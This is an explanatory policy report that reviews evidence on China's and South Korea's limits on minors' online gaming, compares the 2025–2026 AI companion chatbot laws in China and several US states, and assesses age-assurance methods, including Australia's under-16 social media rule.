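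Part of the fall in scores is regression to the mean, because the researchers formed the groups from the first set of scores. A child who answered after an unusually bad week could be wrongly placed in the addiction group and would probably score lower next time, even if nothing had changed. The same effect should also raise low scorers' results a little, and their scores did rise slightly.

The average score for all 459 children, which doesn't depend on how they were grouped, fell by 3.4 points, so they did report fewer problems overall. If every child's underlying score fell by that amount, the remaining 8.5 points of the addiction group's decline would be regression to the mean. Much of the headline result comes from how the researchers divided the children.

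The limit is only one possible cause of the 3.4-point fall. The study had no comparison group of children who were free to play, so it can't separate the effect of the limit from the effects of growing a year older or answering the same questions a third time. The first survey is also a poor "before" measurement, because it began in the month the limit took effect. If some children had already cut back by then, the later fall would look too small. Children in the first survey averaged three hours a week, which was already the new legal maximum.

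### The curfew in South Korea

Two South Korean teams studied the midnight curfew using much larger samples from a national online survey that middle and high school students answer every year.

In *Ex-post evaluation of illegalizing juvenile online game after midnight*, Lee, Kim and Hong (2017) analyzed answers from students aged 13 to 18 in 2011 and 2012. They estimated that the curfew added 1.5 minutes of sleep and lowered the probability of internet addiction by 0.7 percentage points. Only girls seem to have benefited. The curfew also raised the probability of being in a "high-ranked Internet user group" by 1.6 percentage points. If that means heavier users, this increase is the opposite of what the government wanted. The researchers considered the overall effect statistically significant but too small to settle whether the curfew was worthwhile.

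Choi, Cho and colleagues (2018), in *Effect of the Online Game Shutdown Policy on Internet Use*, followed the results until 2015. Like Wang, they compared students under the rule (about 142,000 aged 15 or under) with older students (about 102,000 aged 16 or over).

| Year | Change in younger students' daily internet use, relative to older students | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | −3.6 minutes | 0.001 |
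| 2013 | −3.2 minutes | 0.011 |
| 2014 | −1.1 minutes | 0.384 |
| 2015 | +2.2 minutes | 0.107 |

The small reduction lasted two years and was no longer detectable by the third. The reduction was larger and lasted longer among girls, students with low marks and students who exercised little. Choi and colleagues found no effect on addiction or sleep.

An average change of three or four minutes can hide a much larger change for a few children. If 5 percent of the younger students had been playing for an hour after midnight and all of them stopped, the average for the whole group would have fallen by only three minutes. The survey therefore can't rule out that the curfew worked for the children it was aimed at, but it makes a broad or lasting effect on teenagers' internet use unlikely.

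The shift to mobile games, which the curfew did not cover, could explain why the effect faded. The comparison group also changed, because a 17-year-old in 2014 had spent about two years under the curfew before turning 16. If those years had weakened the older students' habits too, the gap between the groups would have narrowed even though the curfew was still having an effect.

### The industry's three-hour figure

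China's game industry body, a government-run committee affiliated with the regulator, made the best-known claim that the limits had worked. In November 2022 it announced that young people's gaming addiction had been "basically resolved" (The China Project, *China declares underage gaming ban effective*, 2022). The committee and the research firm Gamma Data (伽马数据) based their report on family interviews, thousands of questionnaires and feedback from companies and experts (Chen, *Restriction prevents gaming addiction among minors, report says*, 2022).

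Their main evidence was the share of minors who played less than three hours a week. Yang and colleagues quote the report's figures of 67.76 percent for 2021 and 75.49 percent for 2022. The industry's figures were 75.1 percent for 2024, in 伽马数据's *2024中国游戏产业未成年人保护报告* (2024), and 71 percent for 2025, according to 半月谈's *游戏防沉迷进入“家庭攻坚”阶段* (2025).

The 2024 report, however, puts the 2021 figure at 37.9 percent instead of the 67.76 percent published in 2022, and doesn't explain the change. Between 2021 and 2025, the share rose by 33 points if measured from the lower figure, but by about three if measured from the higher one. The two figures may describe different months of 2021 or different groups of children, but until the industry says which, nobody can use them to measure progress.

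News reports also differ on whom the 2022 figure of 75.49 percent covers. The China Project describes it as a share of young gamers, while Global Times includes minors who do not play at all. CNNIC found that 67.8 percent of minors online regularly played games in 2022. If the 75.49 percent includes the other 32.2 percent, only about 64 percent of regular players played for under three hours.

A more basic problem with the 2024 questionnaire is that it relied on children to admit getting around the limit. It asked minors how they avoided the anti-addiction system if they went over three hours in a week. Just under half said they never went over, and another 25 percent said they stopped when the system prompted them. 伽马数据 added these groups together and counted the total, 75.1 percent, as playing for less than three hours. The 24.9 percent it counted as playing for more were the children who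 admitted to a way around the limit. A child who used a parent's account but didn't admit it would therefore have counted as playing for less than three hours, however long they played.

Even an accurate figure would describe only playing time, not addiction.

### How many children use an adult's account

Estimates of how many children borrow an adult's identity vary widely, partly because researchers ask different people different questions. The South China Morning Post's *China’s young video gamers deterred by Beijing’s harsh rules, but loopholes remain* (2022) reports one of the highest, from the market research firm Niko Partners, which found that more than 80 percent of parents had lent their IDs to children to get around the limits.

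| Survey | Who answered | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues, 2021 | Children who had played at least two hours a day | 14% used a relative's identity and 3% rented an account |
| South China Morning Post, on Niko Partners, 2022 | Parents | More than 80% had lent their ID |
| 伽马数据, 2024 | Minors who play | 17% used an older relative's account or details |
| 伽马数据, 2024 | Parents | 34% had helped the child register with the parent's identity |
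| 半月谈, 2025 | Parents | 45% would help the child register with the parent's identity |

In the 2024 survey, parents reported this twice as often as children did, though both groups may have answered honestly. A child who plays for two hours a week on a mother's account has no limit to avoid, so the question put to children would not cover that use, but the question put to parents would. A regulator would still consider this child outside the system.

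In every survey that asked about both, children borrowed accounts from relatives more often than they rented them from strangers. In the 2025 survey, more than 70 percent of the minors who exceeded the limit had used a parent's or older relative's account or details. Tencent's checks on rented accounts would miss most of these children.

Xiao (2025), in *Mainland China's 2021 restrictions on under-18s' video game time*, disputes which children the 14 percent in Zhou and colleagues' survey represents. He objects that the researchers ignored the 2019 rule, which already limited minors to 1.5 hours on ordinary days. He argues that children who played for two hours or more were therefore "counterplayers" who were already breaking the rules, rather than just heavy players. The objection weakens any claim about players in general, although some of these children may have played offline games or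 divided their time among several companies, which did not share a count of playing time.

In their reply, *High compliance and reduced online gaming time among Chinese adolescents*, Zhou, Liao and colleagues (2025) widened the analysis to 2,715 children with an average age of about 11. They report that 93.6 percent complied and that average playing time fell from 60 to 44 minutes a day. That is still about five hours a week, well over the legal limit of three. The researchers acknowledge that the children may have included offline games. If the children didn't, many of those counted as compliant must have exceeded the limit.

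The school calendar may explain part of the decline, because the limit began on 1 September, as the summer vacation ended. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Potential effects of a gaming restriction policy*, surveyed 546 students in the summer vacation, during term and in the winter vacation. The students' internet use fell during term and partly rebounded in the winter vacation. A child who compares August with December may therefore be describing the effect of going back to school.

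### Why children may hide forbidden play

Children have a reason not to report forbidden play, especially if they use a parent's account without permission. Zhou and colleagues recruited participants through teachers, who introduced the study in class and in parents' WeChat groups. Some children may have worried that a teacher or parent would see their answers. Parents may also play down their own part, since officials and companies increasingly blame them. Survey estimates of account borrowing are therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

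The same reluctance to admit playing can make a limit look more effective than it is. Suppose that 60 percent of minors play games both before and after a limit, but that afterwards one player in six denies it. A survey would then record 50 percent, a fall of 10 percentage points, although nothing had changed. Wang's estimate of the effect on whether minors play at all is about that size. Comparing minors with older students doesn't solve the problem, because the limit gives only minors a reason to deny playing.

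Wang cites research that found a correlation of only about 0.38 between people's reports of their device use and their devices' records. He argues that if people misremember at random, his estimates are less precise but not biased. He accepts that this would not hold if people systematically report too much or too little.

His result for total internet use is harder to explain by dishonesty, because minors had little reason to hide time spent on homework or messages. Some who hid their gaming may also have left it out of their total, but they would have had to leave out a lot to account for 56 minutes a day.

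CNNIC's survey results show the risk of relying on any one question. In 2022, 61.5 percent of minors online said the limits had clearly reduced play by themselves or their classmates, but the share who played mobile games rose from 53.2 percent in 2021 to 62.8 percent. Both can be true if more children played but each played for less time. Because the question about the limits also covered classmates, it can't show how many children had cut back themselves.

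### Why the surveys and the playtime logs differ

The surveys mostly suggest that Chinese minors played less, while Zendle and colleagues found no fall in heavy play in the Unity logs. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers studied different players, games, years and kinds of play.

| Evidence | Players | Period | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zendle and colleagues | All ages, mostly in small developers' games | Mainly 2019 to early 2020 | Share of profiles with more than four hours a day on at least six days a week |
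| Wang | High school students aged 16 to 19 | 2020 and 2022 | Whether students said they played, and their minutes online |
| Yang and colleagues | Rural adolescents, average age 14 | September 2021 to September 2022 | Reported hours of phone games |
| Zhou and colleagues | Students, average age about 11 | Before and after the 2021 limit | Reported minutes of play per day |

If a 16-year-old played Tencent's games for an hour less every evening, Wang's figure for daily play would fall, but she might never have appeared in the logs, let alone as a heavy player.

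Borrowed accounts could widen the gap. If a boy switches to his father's account and doesn't tell an interviewer, a survey records less play by minors while the logs record as much play as before. Researchers could find out how often this happens by asking children about their gaming and, with the family's consent, recording play on the phones they use, but none of these studies did both.

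## What the law asks of AI companions over time

Researchers disagree about how much Chinese children cut their gaming, but nearly all of them tried to measure the time children spent playing or online. The AI companion laws passed in 2025 and 2026 place a wider range of requirements on companies, and an inspector can check only a few of these requirements by measuring time.

These duties fall into four kinds, according to the proof they need. A clock duty, the only kind that resembles a game timer, requires something after a set time, such as a reminder after two hours of use. A state duty requires the company to notice and respond when a user is in a certain condition, such as being dependent or suicidal. A conduct duty covers how the chatbot treats the user throughout, for example by forbidding it to foster dependence or make it hard to leave. An organizational duty requires the company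 to assess risks, file documents or report to an authority.

### China's Interim Measures

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, and four other government bodies issued the Interim Measures on anthropomorphic AI interaction services on 10 April 2026. The Measures contain 32 articles and took effect on 15 July. They apply to services for the public in China that use AI to simulate a person's character, way of thinking and style of communication, and that offer continuing emotional interaction. *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a translation of the full text by the Japanese law firm City-Yuwa, lists care, companionship and support as examples of such interaction. Customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and research are exempt only if they involve no continuing emotional interaction. A general chatbot that a teenager confides in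 every night could therefore be covered.

The Cyberspace Administration's draft of December 2025 covered any emotional interaction, but the final version added the word "continuing". *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (段, 王 and colleagues, 2026), a commentary by lawyers at the firm Han Kun, treats that word as the decisive test. The rules mainly target long-term companionship and don't cover a single exchange with a customer service bot. An inspector may therefore have to look at several conversations just to decide whether a service is covered.

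For every two hours of continuous use, a company must remind users of any age, in the chat or in a pop-up, to pay attention to how long they have been using the service. The company does not have to suggest a break or end the session. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) lists this reminder among the duties toward users who show signs of dependence, but Article 18 puts it in a separate sentence that applies to any continuous use.

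When users show signs of excessive dependence or addiction, the company must show them a prominent notice that the content comes from an AI. It must also be able to warn users about over-dependence and guide them on emotional boundaries. Article 10 forbids the company from making it a goal of the service to replace social contact, control users' psychology or induce dependence. To prove a breach, a regulator would need evidence of the company's intent, such as design documents or staff targets.

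Article 8 also bans the behavior itself, but English versions differ on whether a regulator must prove all three parts of the ban: catering to users excessively, inducing emotional dependence or addiction, and damaging their real relationships. Latham & Watkins' summary joins the parts with "and", while Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report in English, uses "or". The Chinese wording that 段 and colleagues give has only a comma before the last part. If all three are required, the regulator needs evidence that a user's friendships or family ties suffered, which chat records alone would rarely supply. If one is enough, months of flattery could be a breach even if the user's friendships were unharmed.

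Companies must also give users an easy way to end a conversation. When a user asks to leave by closing a window, speaking a command or typing a keyword, the service must stop promptly and may not continue the conversation to keep the user there.

If a user shows extreme emotions, the chatbot must respond with calming content and encourage them to seek help. If the user is clearly about to harm themselves, or faces a major financial loss, the company must intervene and promptly contact a guardian or emergency contact.

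Minors get further protection. Companies may not offer them virtual relatives or partners, and need a parent's consent to offer other companion services to children under 14. They must provide a minor mode with settings for time limits and regular reminders of reality. Guardians must be able to receive risk alerts, see an overview of the minor's use, block particular characters and limit spending. These protections depend on the company recognizing that the user is a minor. Unlike the gaming rules, the Measures set no maximum number of hours, so two 15-year-olds with different settings could lawfully have very different limits.

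### California, New York and the laws of 2026

California's *Senate Bill No. 243*, signed on 13 October 2025, covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship across multiple interactions. A company must have a protocol to prevent suicidal content and must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. If it knows that a user is a minor, it must also display a notice during "continuing" interactions, at least once every three hours, that suggests a break and makes clear that the user is talking to a machine. A child who uses a parent's account may never see this notice, because the company may not know that the user is a minor.

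New York's companion law took effect on 5 November 2025 and protects users of all ages. The text archived in AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025) requires companies to make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts and self-harm and refer the user to crisis services. Companies must also tell users that they are not communicating with a human, at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours if it continues. The governor's announcement, in Flack Broadcasting's *Governor Hochul announces safeguards for AI companions operating in New York State*, presents these notices as a way to "interrupt extended use". However, the notices don't have to mention time or a break, and of the three reminders, only California's has to suggest a break.

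New York defines an AI companion as a system that remembers earlier sessions to personalize later ones, asks emotional questions unprompted, and keeps up a dialogue about personal matters. A tester who opened a new account for ten minutes might not see the first of these features.

California's legislators originally wanted to regulate how chatbots keep users engaged. The California Assembly's committee analysis, *SB 243*, summarizes an earlier version of the bill that would have required reasonable steps to stop a chatbot from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging more use. The trade groups TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed that version. The final law does not include this requirement.

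Conduct duties returned in March 2026, when Washington and Oregon passed companion chatbot laws that take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mayer Brown's *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026). Washington's law restricts "manipulative engagement techniques" toward minors. Examples in IAPP's *A view from DC as chatbots go mainstream new laws proliferate* include imitating a romantic partnership and asking for gifts or purchases as though the relationship depended on them.

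California's second law, SB 1119, followed on 10 September. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that the law will impose time limits for minors, require safety plans and make companies alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. Time limits are closer to China's gaming rules than reminders are. The law also bars emotionally manipulative behavior and requires safety assessments and independent audits, according to Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a policy group, who spoke to LaCasse for *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*.

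On 28 October, New York's governor signed a second law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. It bans 12 categories of chatbot features for minors, including pretending to be human and encouraging self-harm, with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation.

LaCasse counts 12 states that had passed some form of chatbot safety law by July 2026. Idaho's and Nebraska's take effect on 1 July 2027, according to WashU Law. Some states require reminders every hour for minors and every three hours for adults, according to MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws*. Arizona's governor vetoed a similar bill.

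### What an inspector would have to prove

| Kind and law | Trigger | Duty | Proof required | Who enforces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clock: China | Every 2 hours of continuous use | Remind the user to watch the time | Times of use and of reminders | Cyberspace offices and other authorities |
| Clock: California, 2025 | At least every 3 hours of continuing interaction with a known minor | Suggest a break; state that the chatbot is not human | The same, plus what the company knew about age | Injured people, by suing |
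| Clock: New York, 2025 | Start of an interaction, then at least every 3 hours | State that the chatbot is not human | Times of use and of notices | Attorney general |
| State: China | Company finds signs of excessive dependence | Show a prominent AI notice | The user's history and what the company noticed | Cyberspace offices and other authorities |
| State: California and New York, 2025 | User expresses suicidal thoughts or self-harm | Refer to crisis services | The user's message and the response | As above for each state |
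| Conduct: China | Throughout the service | Do not foster dependence or obstruct leaving | Conversations over time; effects on the user | Cyberspace offices and other authorities |
| Conduct: Washington, from 2027 | Throughout use by minors | No manipulative engagement techniques | Conversations, often over many sessions | Injured people, by suing |
| Organizational: China | Launch, major change, user threshold or serious risk | Assess safety and file a report | The report and the records behind it | Provincial cyberspace offices |
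| Organizational: California, 2025 | Yearly from 1 July 2027 | Report crisis referrals and protocols | The report and the records behind it | Office of Suicide Prevention receives it; injured people can sue |

An inspector can test a duty to remind users after a set period by using the service for two or three hours and waiting for the notice. But the reminder is a weak sign of dependence. A user who chats for 1 hour 50 minutes every night for 90 nights spends 165 hours with the chatbot without triggering China's reminder, while someone who chats just once for two and a half hours triggers it.

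A tester can type a message about suicide and see whether the chatbot refers them to a crisis line. Dependence is harder to check because it usually has to be inferred from a pattern, and China's duty begins only when the company finds one. A company probably couldn't avoid the duty by not looking, because the Measures separately require it to identify users' safety risks and be able to warn of over-dependence. But they don't specify which signs it must look for or how often it must check. A regulator could therefore more easily show that a company ignored the warning signs it used than that it should have used better ones.

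Among the conduct duties, the right to leave is the easiest to test, since the tester only has to type the exit keyword. But if a teenager writes "I should go to bed" and the chatbot begs her to stay, it is unclear whether she has asked to leave under Article 19, because the examples there are deliberate commands, though the list is not exhaustive. One such reply might be harmless, but the same reply every night for a month would be better evidence that the chatbot was fostering dependence. Mondaq's *Washington's new AI companion chatbot law* makes a similar point about sustained interactions, in which a companion might repeatedly use borderline techniques.

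### A six-minute pause

Even time-based duties are harder to apply than they look. Suppose a 16-year-old, registered under her real age, chats with an AI companion on her phone from 20:00 to 21:55, then on a tablet with the same account from 22:01 to midnight. When should the first timed reminder appear?

| How the company counts | China | California and New York |
|---|---|---|
| From 20:00, including the pause | 22:01, when she returns | 23:00 |
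| Chat time only, leaving out the pause | 22:06 | 23:06 |
| From zero after the pause | 00:01, after she has stopped | 01:01, after she has stopped |

If the pause restarts the count, she chats for 3 hours 54 minutes in one evening without a timed reminder under any of the three laws. The other two methods differ by only a few minutes.

The Measures are fairly clear that the user's switch to a tablet doesn't restart the count. They refer to continuous use of the service, not of a device, and they require users to register, so the company can recognize her on both devices. If she had switched to another company's chatbot instead, that company would have had no record of her first two hours. The Measures don't require companies to pool their counts, and they restrict sharing users' interaction data with third parties.

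The laws don't define "continuous", so it is unclear whether a pause cancels a reminder. If a trip to the bathroom can cancel it, the reminder arguably loses most of its purpose. But one could also argue that the word must exclude some pauses, and that a user who stops on her own has already done what a reminder is meant to encourage. Neither argument establishes whether the pause must last six minutes, half an hour or a night's sleep to count.

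California's and New York's laws both use the word "continuing" without defining it. The law firm ZwillGen reads California's version as three hours of "continuous use", but "continuing" could also describe a conversation that someone resumes after a short pause.

Under the New York State Senate's *§ 1702. Notifications* (2025), the opening notice "need not exceed once per day", so a user who saw it at 20:00 need not see it again at 22:01. China's draft Measures would have required companies to tell users at each new login that they were dealing with an AI, according to SESEC's account of the draft, so she would have seen a notice if she had to log in on the tablet. Article 18 of the final Measures no longer lists a new login as a trigger.

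China's 2007 gaming standard reset a player's count of playing time only after five hours offline, so shorter breaks did not restart it. Regulators could write a similar rule for chatbots, though they would also have to decide whether an open app counts as use when nobody is typing.

### Assessments, reports and audits

Chinese companies must assess a service's safety when they launch it, add companion features or use new technology to change it significantly. They must assess it again when it reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users, or when it may threaten national security or the public interest. Even a companion app with 50 users needs an assessment at launch, because the user thresholds only trigger additional ones.

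The company sends its report to the provincial cyberspace office. The report must cover how the company handles crises and complaints, how many users it has, how old they are and how long they use the service. Dependence is not listed by name, although the list ends with a catch-all for other important matters. A company could describe usage times in detail without estimating how many users had become dependent.

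Provincial offices review these reports on paper every year. They can order a new assessment if a company has not done one properly, and can inspect the company on site if they think it necessary. App stores must check that a companion app has completed its assessment and filings. Companies must keep the network logs required by law, but users may delete their chat histories, which could remove the best evidence of how a relationship developed. The Measures don't require companies to publish their assessments.

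California will publish very little data. From 1 July 2027, companies must report how many crisis referrals they issued in the previous calendar year and describe their protocols for handling suicidal thoughts. The law allows the report to include "only" this information, so it will not cover break reminders or hours of use. The referral count has the same weakness as Tencent's count of checks on rented accounts, since it could rise because a company got better at recognizing distress or because more of its users were in distress.

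New York's 2025 law requires no regular reports, so the attorney general must get evidence in other ways. Under the October 2026 law, her office will run a portal for complaints about unsafe chatbot interactions. A parent can report an alarming conversation there, but is much less likely to notice a slow change over three months. The independent audits in California's second law could cover such changes if auditors see more than isolated conversations.

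### Why governments acted, and what critics say

Chinese officials presented the Measures as a response to emotional dependence on companion bots, Xinhua (2026) reported when the rules took effect. 段 and colleagues attribute the ban on fostering dependence to a worry that an always patient and positive AI may change what people expect of each other and weaken their social skills. Chen Liang, a law school dean quoted by Economic Information Daily, expects the rules to push companies away from maximizing engagement.

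In the United States, legislators reacted mainly to suicides. California named its second law after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after using ChatGPT. Lecher reports that OpenAI supported that law.

The most common objection is that the rules are vague. In *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, 董 and 汪 (2026), legal scholars at Xiamen University, argue that "emotional interaction" is too abstract and could subject low-risk tools to strict regulation. They suggest four signs that a service should be covered: it has continuing exchanges with the same user, adapts to that person, goes beyond the task into comfort or companionship, and exists mainly to build a relationship. They also point out that the final Measures dropped the draft's definition of a provider, leaving it unclear how far the duties apply to a company that only supplies the underlying model.

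Gluck makes a similar complaint about New York's second law, telling LaCasse that it is unclear where ordinary responsiveness ends and banned behavior begins. Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* predicted that the Chinese draft would be extremely difficult for companies to put into practice. A more exact rule would be easier to follow but easier to evade, since a company that knew which phrases counted as manipulation could train its chatbot to use others.

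A second objection concerns autonomy. 辛 (2026), a researcher at Fudan University, compares the Chinese draft with the first California and New York laws in *价值嵌入与程序防御*. She argues that the American laws leave the form and depth of the relationship to the user and intervene only in extreme cases such as suicide, while China treats users as vulnerable and tries to protect their place in society. The American laws of 2026 narrow that difference, but mostly for minors, whereas China's duties concerning user dependence also cover adults.

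An adult may reasonably value a companion that others consider a bad habit. A reminder every two hours is a small intrusion, but a company has to watch how someone's emotional life develops to detect dependence. 董 and 汪 object that the Measures identify vulnerable users by age alone, and propose risk assessments that also consider mental condition, before and during use. These assessments could identify fragile adults whom the present rules overlook. 董 and 汪 accept that the information is sensitive and argue that companies should not normally use the results to deny people access. Even so, people might have to reveal a great deal about their health to talk to a chatbot.

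The third objection is cost. In *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here’s What It’s Doing About Them*, Singer and Sheehan (2026) warned that the draft could impose significant new burdens on companies. 董 and 汪 worry that strict rules will discourage experiments before business models have settled. According to 段 and colleagues, outside centers can help small and medium-sized companies with a separate ethics review, and some companies that have completed their filings can skip part of that review. But each company still has to assess its service and watch for dependence. Small game operators sometimes ran games without any anti-addiction system, which is a reason to take the objection seriously.

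### Enforcement so far

The best-known actions against companion apps rest on older laws. 董 and 汪 recount that Chinese authorities summoned the operator of the chat app Zhumengdao in June 2025, after media reports that AI chat software had led a 10-year-old girl to cut her wrist. Italy's data protection authority fined the companion app Replika 5 million euros. In a Florida case brought after a 14-year-old's suicide, a federal court allowed product liability claims over the design of the companion app Character.AI to go forward. 段 and colleagues report that the court declined, at that early stage, to accept that a chatbot's output is automatically protected speech.

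The penalties in the new laws vary widely. Under China's rules, where no other law sets a penalty, authorities can warn a company and order it to correct the problem. If it refuses or the case is serious, they can stop the service and fine the company 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. The fine rises to between 100,000 and 200,000 yuan if the breach endangers life or health and causes harm. The top ordinary fine therefore equals the minimum fine that the Xiamen game platform paid for letting a minor play at night. An order to stop the service would cost a large company far more.

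New York's attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day under the 2025 law, so two days of violations could cost a company about as much as China's maximum fine. California lets injured people claim at least $1,000 per violation, but a user who never received a break reminder would have to show that the omission injured her, which may be hard if she would have ignored it. Washington's law, which takes effect in January 2027, will let courts triple an injured person's damages, with the increase capped at $25,000.

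## Age checks on chatbots and social media

Most chatbot and social media companies outside China have no national identity system to check against, so they rely on other kinds of age assurance (methods of establishing a user's age). Some of these could in principle detect a girl using her mother's account, which China's identity check misses. But the best evidence so far comes from Australia's restrictions on social media accounts for under-16s, and many platforms there seem to have barely checked users' ages.

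### How chatbot companies establish age

The simplest age check is to ask users their age, which works only if children answer honestly. Companies can also infer age from how someone uses the service, estimate it from a face, or read it from an identity document. A document gives an exact date of birth but reveals the most about the user, and a child can borrow one.

OpenAI uses a model to estimate whether ChatGPT users are under 18. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, the model examines how long an account has existed, when and how the person uses it, and the general topics they discuss. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* also lists the age the user gave. If the model estimates that the user is under 18, ChatGPT moves the account to a version for teenagers, even if the user gave an adult's date of birth. The user can keep chatting, but ChatGPT may withhold graphic violence,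 romantic or sexual roleplay and some other content. An adult wrongly classified as under 18 can correct the mistake by sending a live selfie or an identity document, depending on the country, to Persona, an outside verification company.

Appeals correct only one kind of mistake, because an adult placed in the teenage version has a reason to complain, while a 15-year-old classified as an adult does not. OpenAI also stops predicting a user's age once Persona has confirmed that they are an adult, so if an older brother completed the check for a 14-year-old, OpenAI would no longer look for signs that the user is a child. By contrast, Australia's regulator, eSafety, tells social media platforms in a Chinese-language FAQ to recheck an account that has already passed if later signs suggest that the user is under 16.

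OpenAI's explanation gives no error rates, so outsiders can't tell how many teenagers the model finds.

Character.AI is a service where people talk to invented characters. In October 2025 it announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat, its main feature, by 25 November (Fortune, 2025). Until then it limited them to two hours a day, and it planned to lower that limit in steps. The company said it would check ages with its own model and outside tools, according to *Inside Character.AI and OpenAI’s policy changes to protect younger and vulnerable users*. Local News Matters reported that users in the United States would have to verify their age for open-ended chat, while minors would get "Stories", a guided form of interactive fiction. Teenagers can still make videos and streams with the characters, according to an eSafety guide.

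Character.AI bars children from open-ended chat, so if it recognizes a child, it no longer has to judge whether months of such chat are making that child dependent. A child it mistakes for an adult gets the adult service, much as children with adults' accounts could enter the two Chinese games that barred minors. Mistaking an adult for a child also matters more than on ChatGPT, because the adult loses the main feature instead of some content.

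### What happened in Australia

Since 10 December 2025, Australian law has required social media platforms to take reasonable steps to prevent under-16s from holding accounts. Companies face penalties of up to 49.5 million Australian dollars, which don't apply to children or parents. eSafety considers the law to cover ten platforms, including YouTube, TikTok, Snapchat and Instagram. Services mainly for messaging or online games are exempt.

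eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026) compares the answers of the same 803 children, aged 10 to 15, shortly before the rule and about three months after it began.

| | November–December 2025 | March–April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Held an account on an age-restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Used such a platform in the past four weeks | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| Used messaging services at least daily | 40.5% | 52.3% |
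| Played online games every day | 26.4% | 29.0% |
| Parent unaware, among children who used social media | 23.3% | 33.3% |

About a quarter of the children who had held accounts no longer had any. Most of them still used the platforms, because people can watch much of YouTube and TikTok without logging in. Not having an account may still protect them somewhat, since eSafety argues that logged-out users see fewer of the features designed to keep people watching.

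The increase in messaging and gaming may have come from children switching away from social media, but the survey had no comparison group, and children's habits may vary over the school year. eSafety found no significant change in how often children used AI chatbots.

The 357 children who still had accounts could give more than one reason. Half said that a platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age, 37 percent said their account listed them as 16 or over, and 18 percent said an age check had got their age wrong. Only 7 percent had used a VPN, and 11 percent had help from a parent. eSafety concludes that the platforms' weak checks were the main problem. The answers mostly support this, although a child who was never asked can't know whether a model had checked the account in the background and wrongly classified its user as an adult.

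A smaller academic study by Barnes, Hall and colleagues, *Assessing early effects of Australia’s Social Media Minimum Age Act* (2026), followed 408 adolescents aged 12 to 17 and found similar results. More than 85 percent of those under 16 still used restricted platforms three months after the law took effect, according to the University of Newcastle's *Australia’s social media age restrictions show limited early impact, new research finds* (2026). About two-thirds had encountered an age check, but the most common kinds were photo checks and simply being asked their age. Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026) reports that between 15 and 19 percent had used a fake account and between 9 and 29 percent had used someone else's.

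Daily use fell slightly among those aged 14 and 15 but rose among those over 16. The small fall understates the age limit's effect if the younger group's use would otherwise have risen too, and Wang made a similar assumption when he compared Chinese minors with older schoolmates. But some of those over 16 may have increased their use because they had reached the legal age.

The Age Verification Providers Association, the trade body for companies that sell age checks, argues in *BMJ publishes research confirming age assurance is not being deployed in Australia* that platforms barely used the checks, so nobody has properly tested the law. Its members would profit from more checks, but eSafety's survey partly supports the argument. However, nearly one in five of the children who kept accounts said that a check had misjudged their age, so wider use of the same technology would not solve the whole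 problem.

KJR, a firm that ran the government's earlier trial of age-check technology, opened 50 accounts on nine of the ten platforms and gave the user's age as 16. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Australia’s under-16 social media ban stumbles at the first age check* that no platform asked for proof. This is good evidence that a child can get through sign-up with a false age. It is weaker evidence about whether platforms can infer age from behavior, because that takes time and a user who behaves like a child. If adults operated the test accounts, an age-inference model would have been right not to flag them.

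### How children got past the checks

Surveys show how common each way around age checks is but explain little about why children choose it. *From Phreaking to Sneaking* (2026), by Nansen, Sandberg and colleagues, draws on five focus groups held between December 2025 and February 2026 with 15 children aged 12 to 16. The children described false birth dates, spare accounts, borrowed identities and tricks to look older to a camera. Some had lost accounts and got them back within days. The children learned what worked from friends, school conversations and social media.

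One 16-year-old scanned his own face for his younger sister's account. Chinese game companies have the same problem with adults who pass face checks for children. But in Australia, children often didn't need an older relative's help. Participants knew about VPNs but had found easier methods, which fits eSafety's low figure for VPN use.

Some children obeyed for reasons unrelated to the technology. One girl skipped the face check because she wasn't sure her parents would allow it, and a boy said parents have more power than the government because they can delete the app. The participants were middle-class and lived in cities, and 15 children are too few to estimate how common any of this is. The children may also have exaggerated their skill in front of friends.

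### Why age estimates fail near the limit

The government's trial found that estimating age from faces works well for people far from the age limit, but error rates rise close to 16, according to eSafety's compliance update *Social Media Minimum Age* (2026). The update doesn't give the rates. Nansen and colleagues, citing tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, also note that some errors vary with skin tone.

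Some platforms made this weakness worse. At least one invited users who had given an age under 16 to take an age check in case they had entered it wrongly. This protected older users, but it also gave 14- and 15-year-olds a reason to try to pass it. Some platforms allowed ten or more attempts at the same check, although good practice is no more than five.

Retries can turn a fairly accurate check into a poor one. If a check wrongly passes a 15-year-old one time in five and each attempt is independent, the chance of passing at least once is 67 percent after five attempts (1 − 0.8⁵) and 89 percent after ten. In practice the attempts would not be independent, because the face is the same each time, so the increase would probably be smaller. But a child can change the lighting or their appearance between attempts.

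A company can reduce such errors by raising the age threshold, for example by asking anyone who looks under 20 for further proof of age. It would then have to ask many adults too.

### An invented example of the trade-off

Suppose a chatbot has 1,000,000 users, of whom 10 percent are minors. Its age model correctly flags 90 percent of the minors and wrongly flags 5 percent of the adults. It therefore flags 90,000 minors and 45,000 adults, and misses 10,000 minors. Because adults outnumber minors nine to one, one in three flagged users is an adult, even though the model wrongly flags only one adult in 20.

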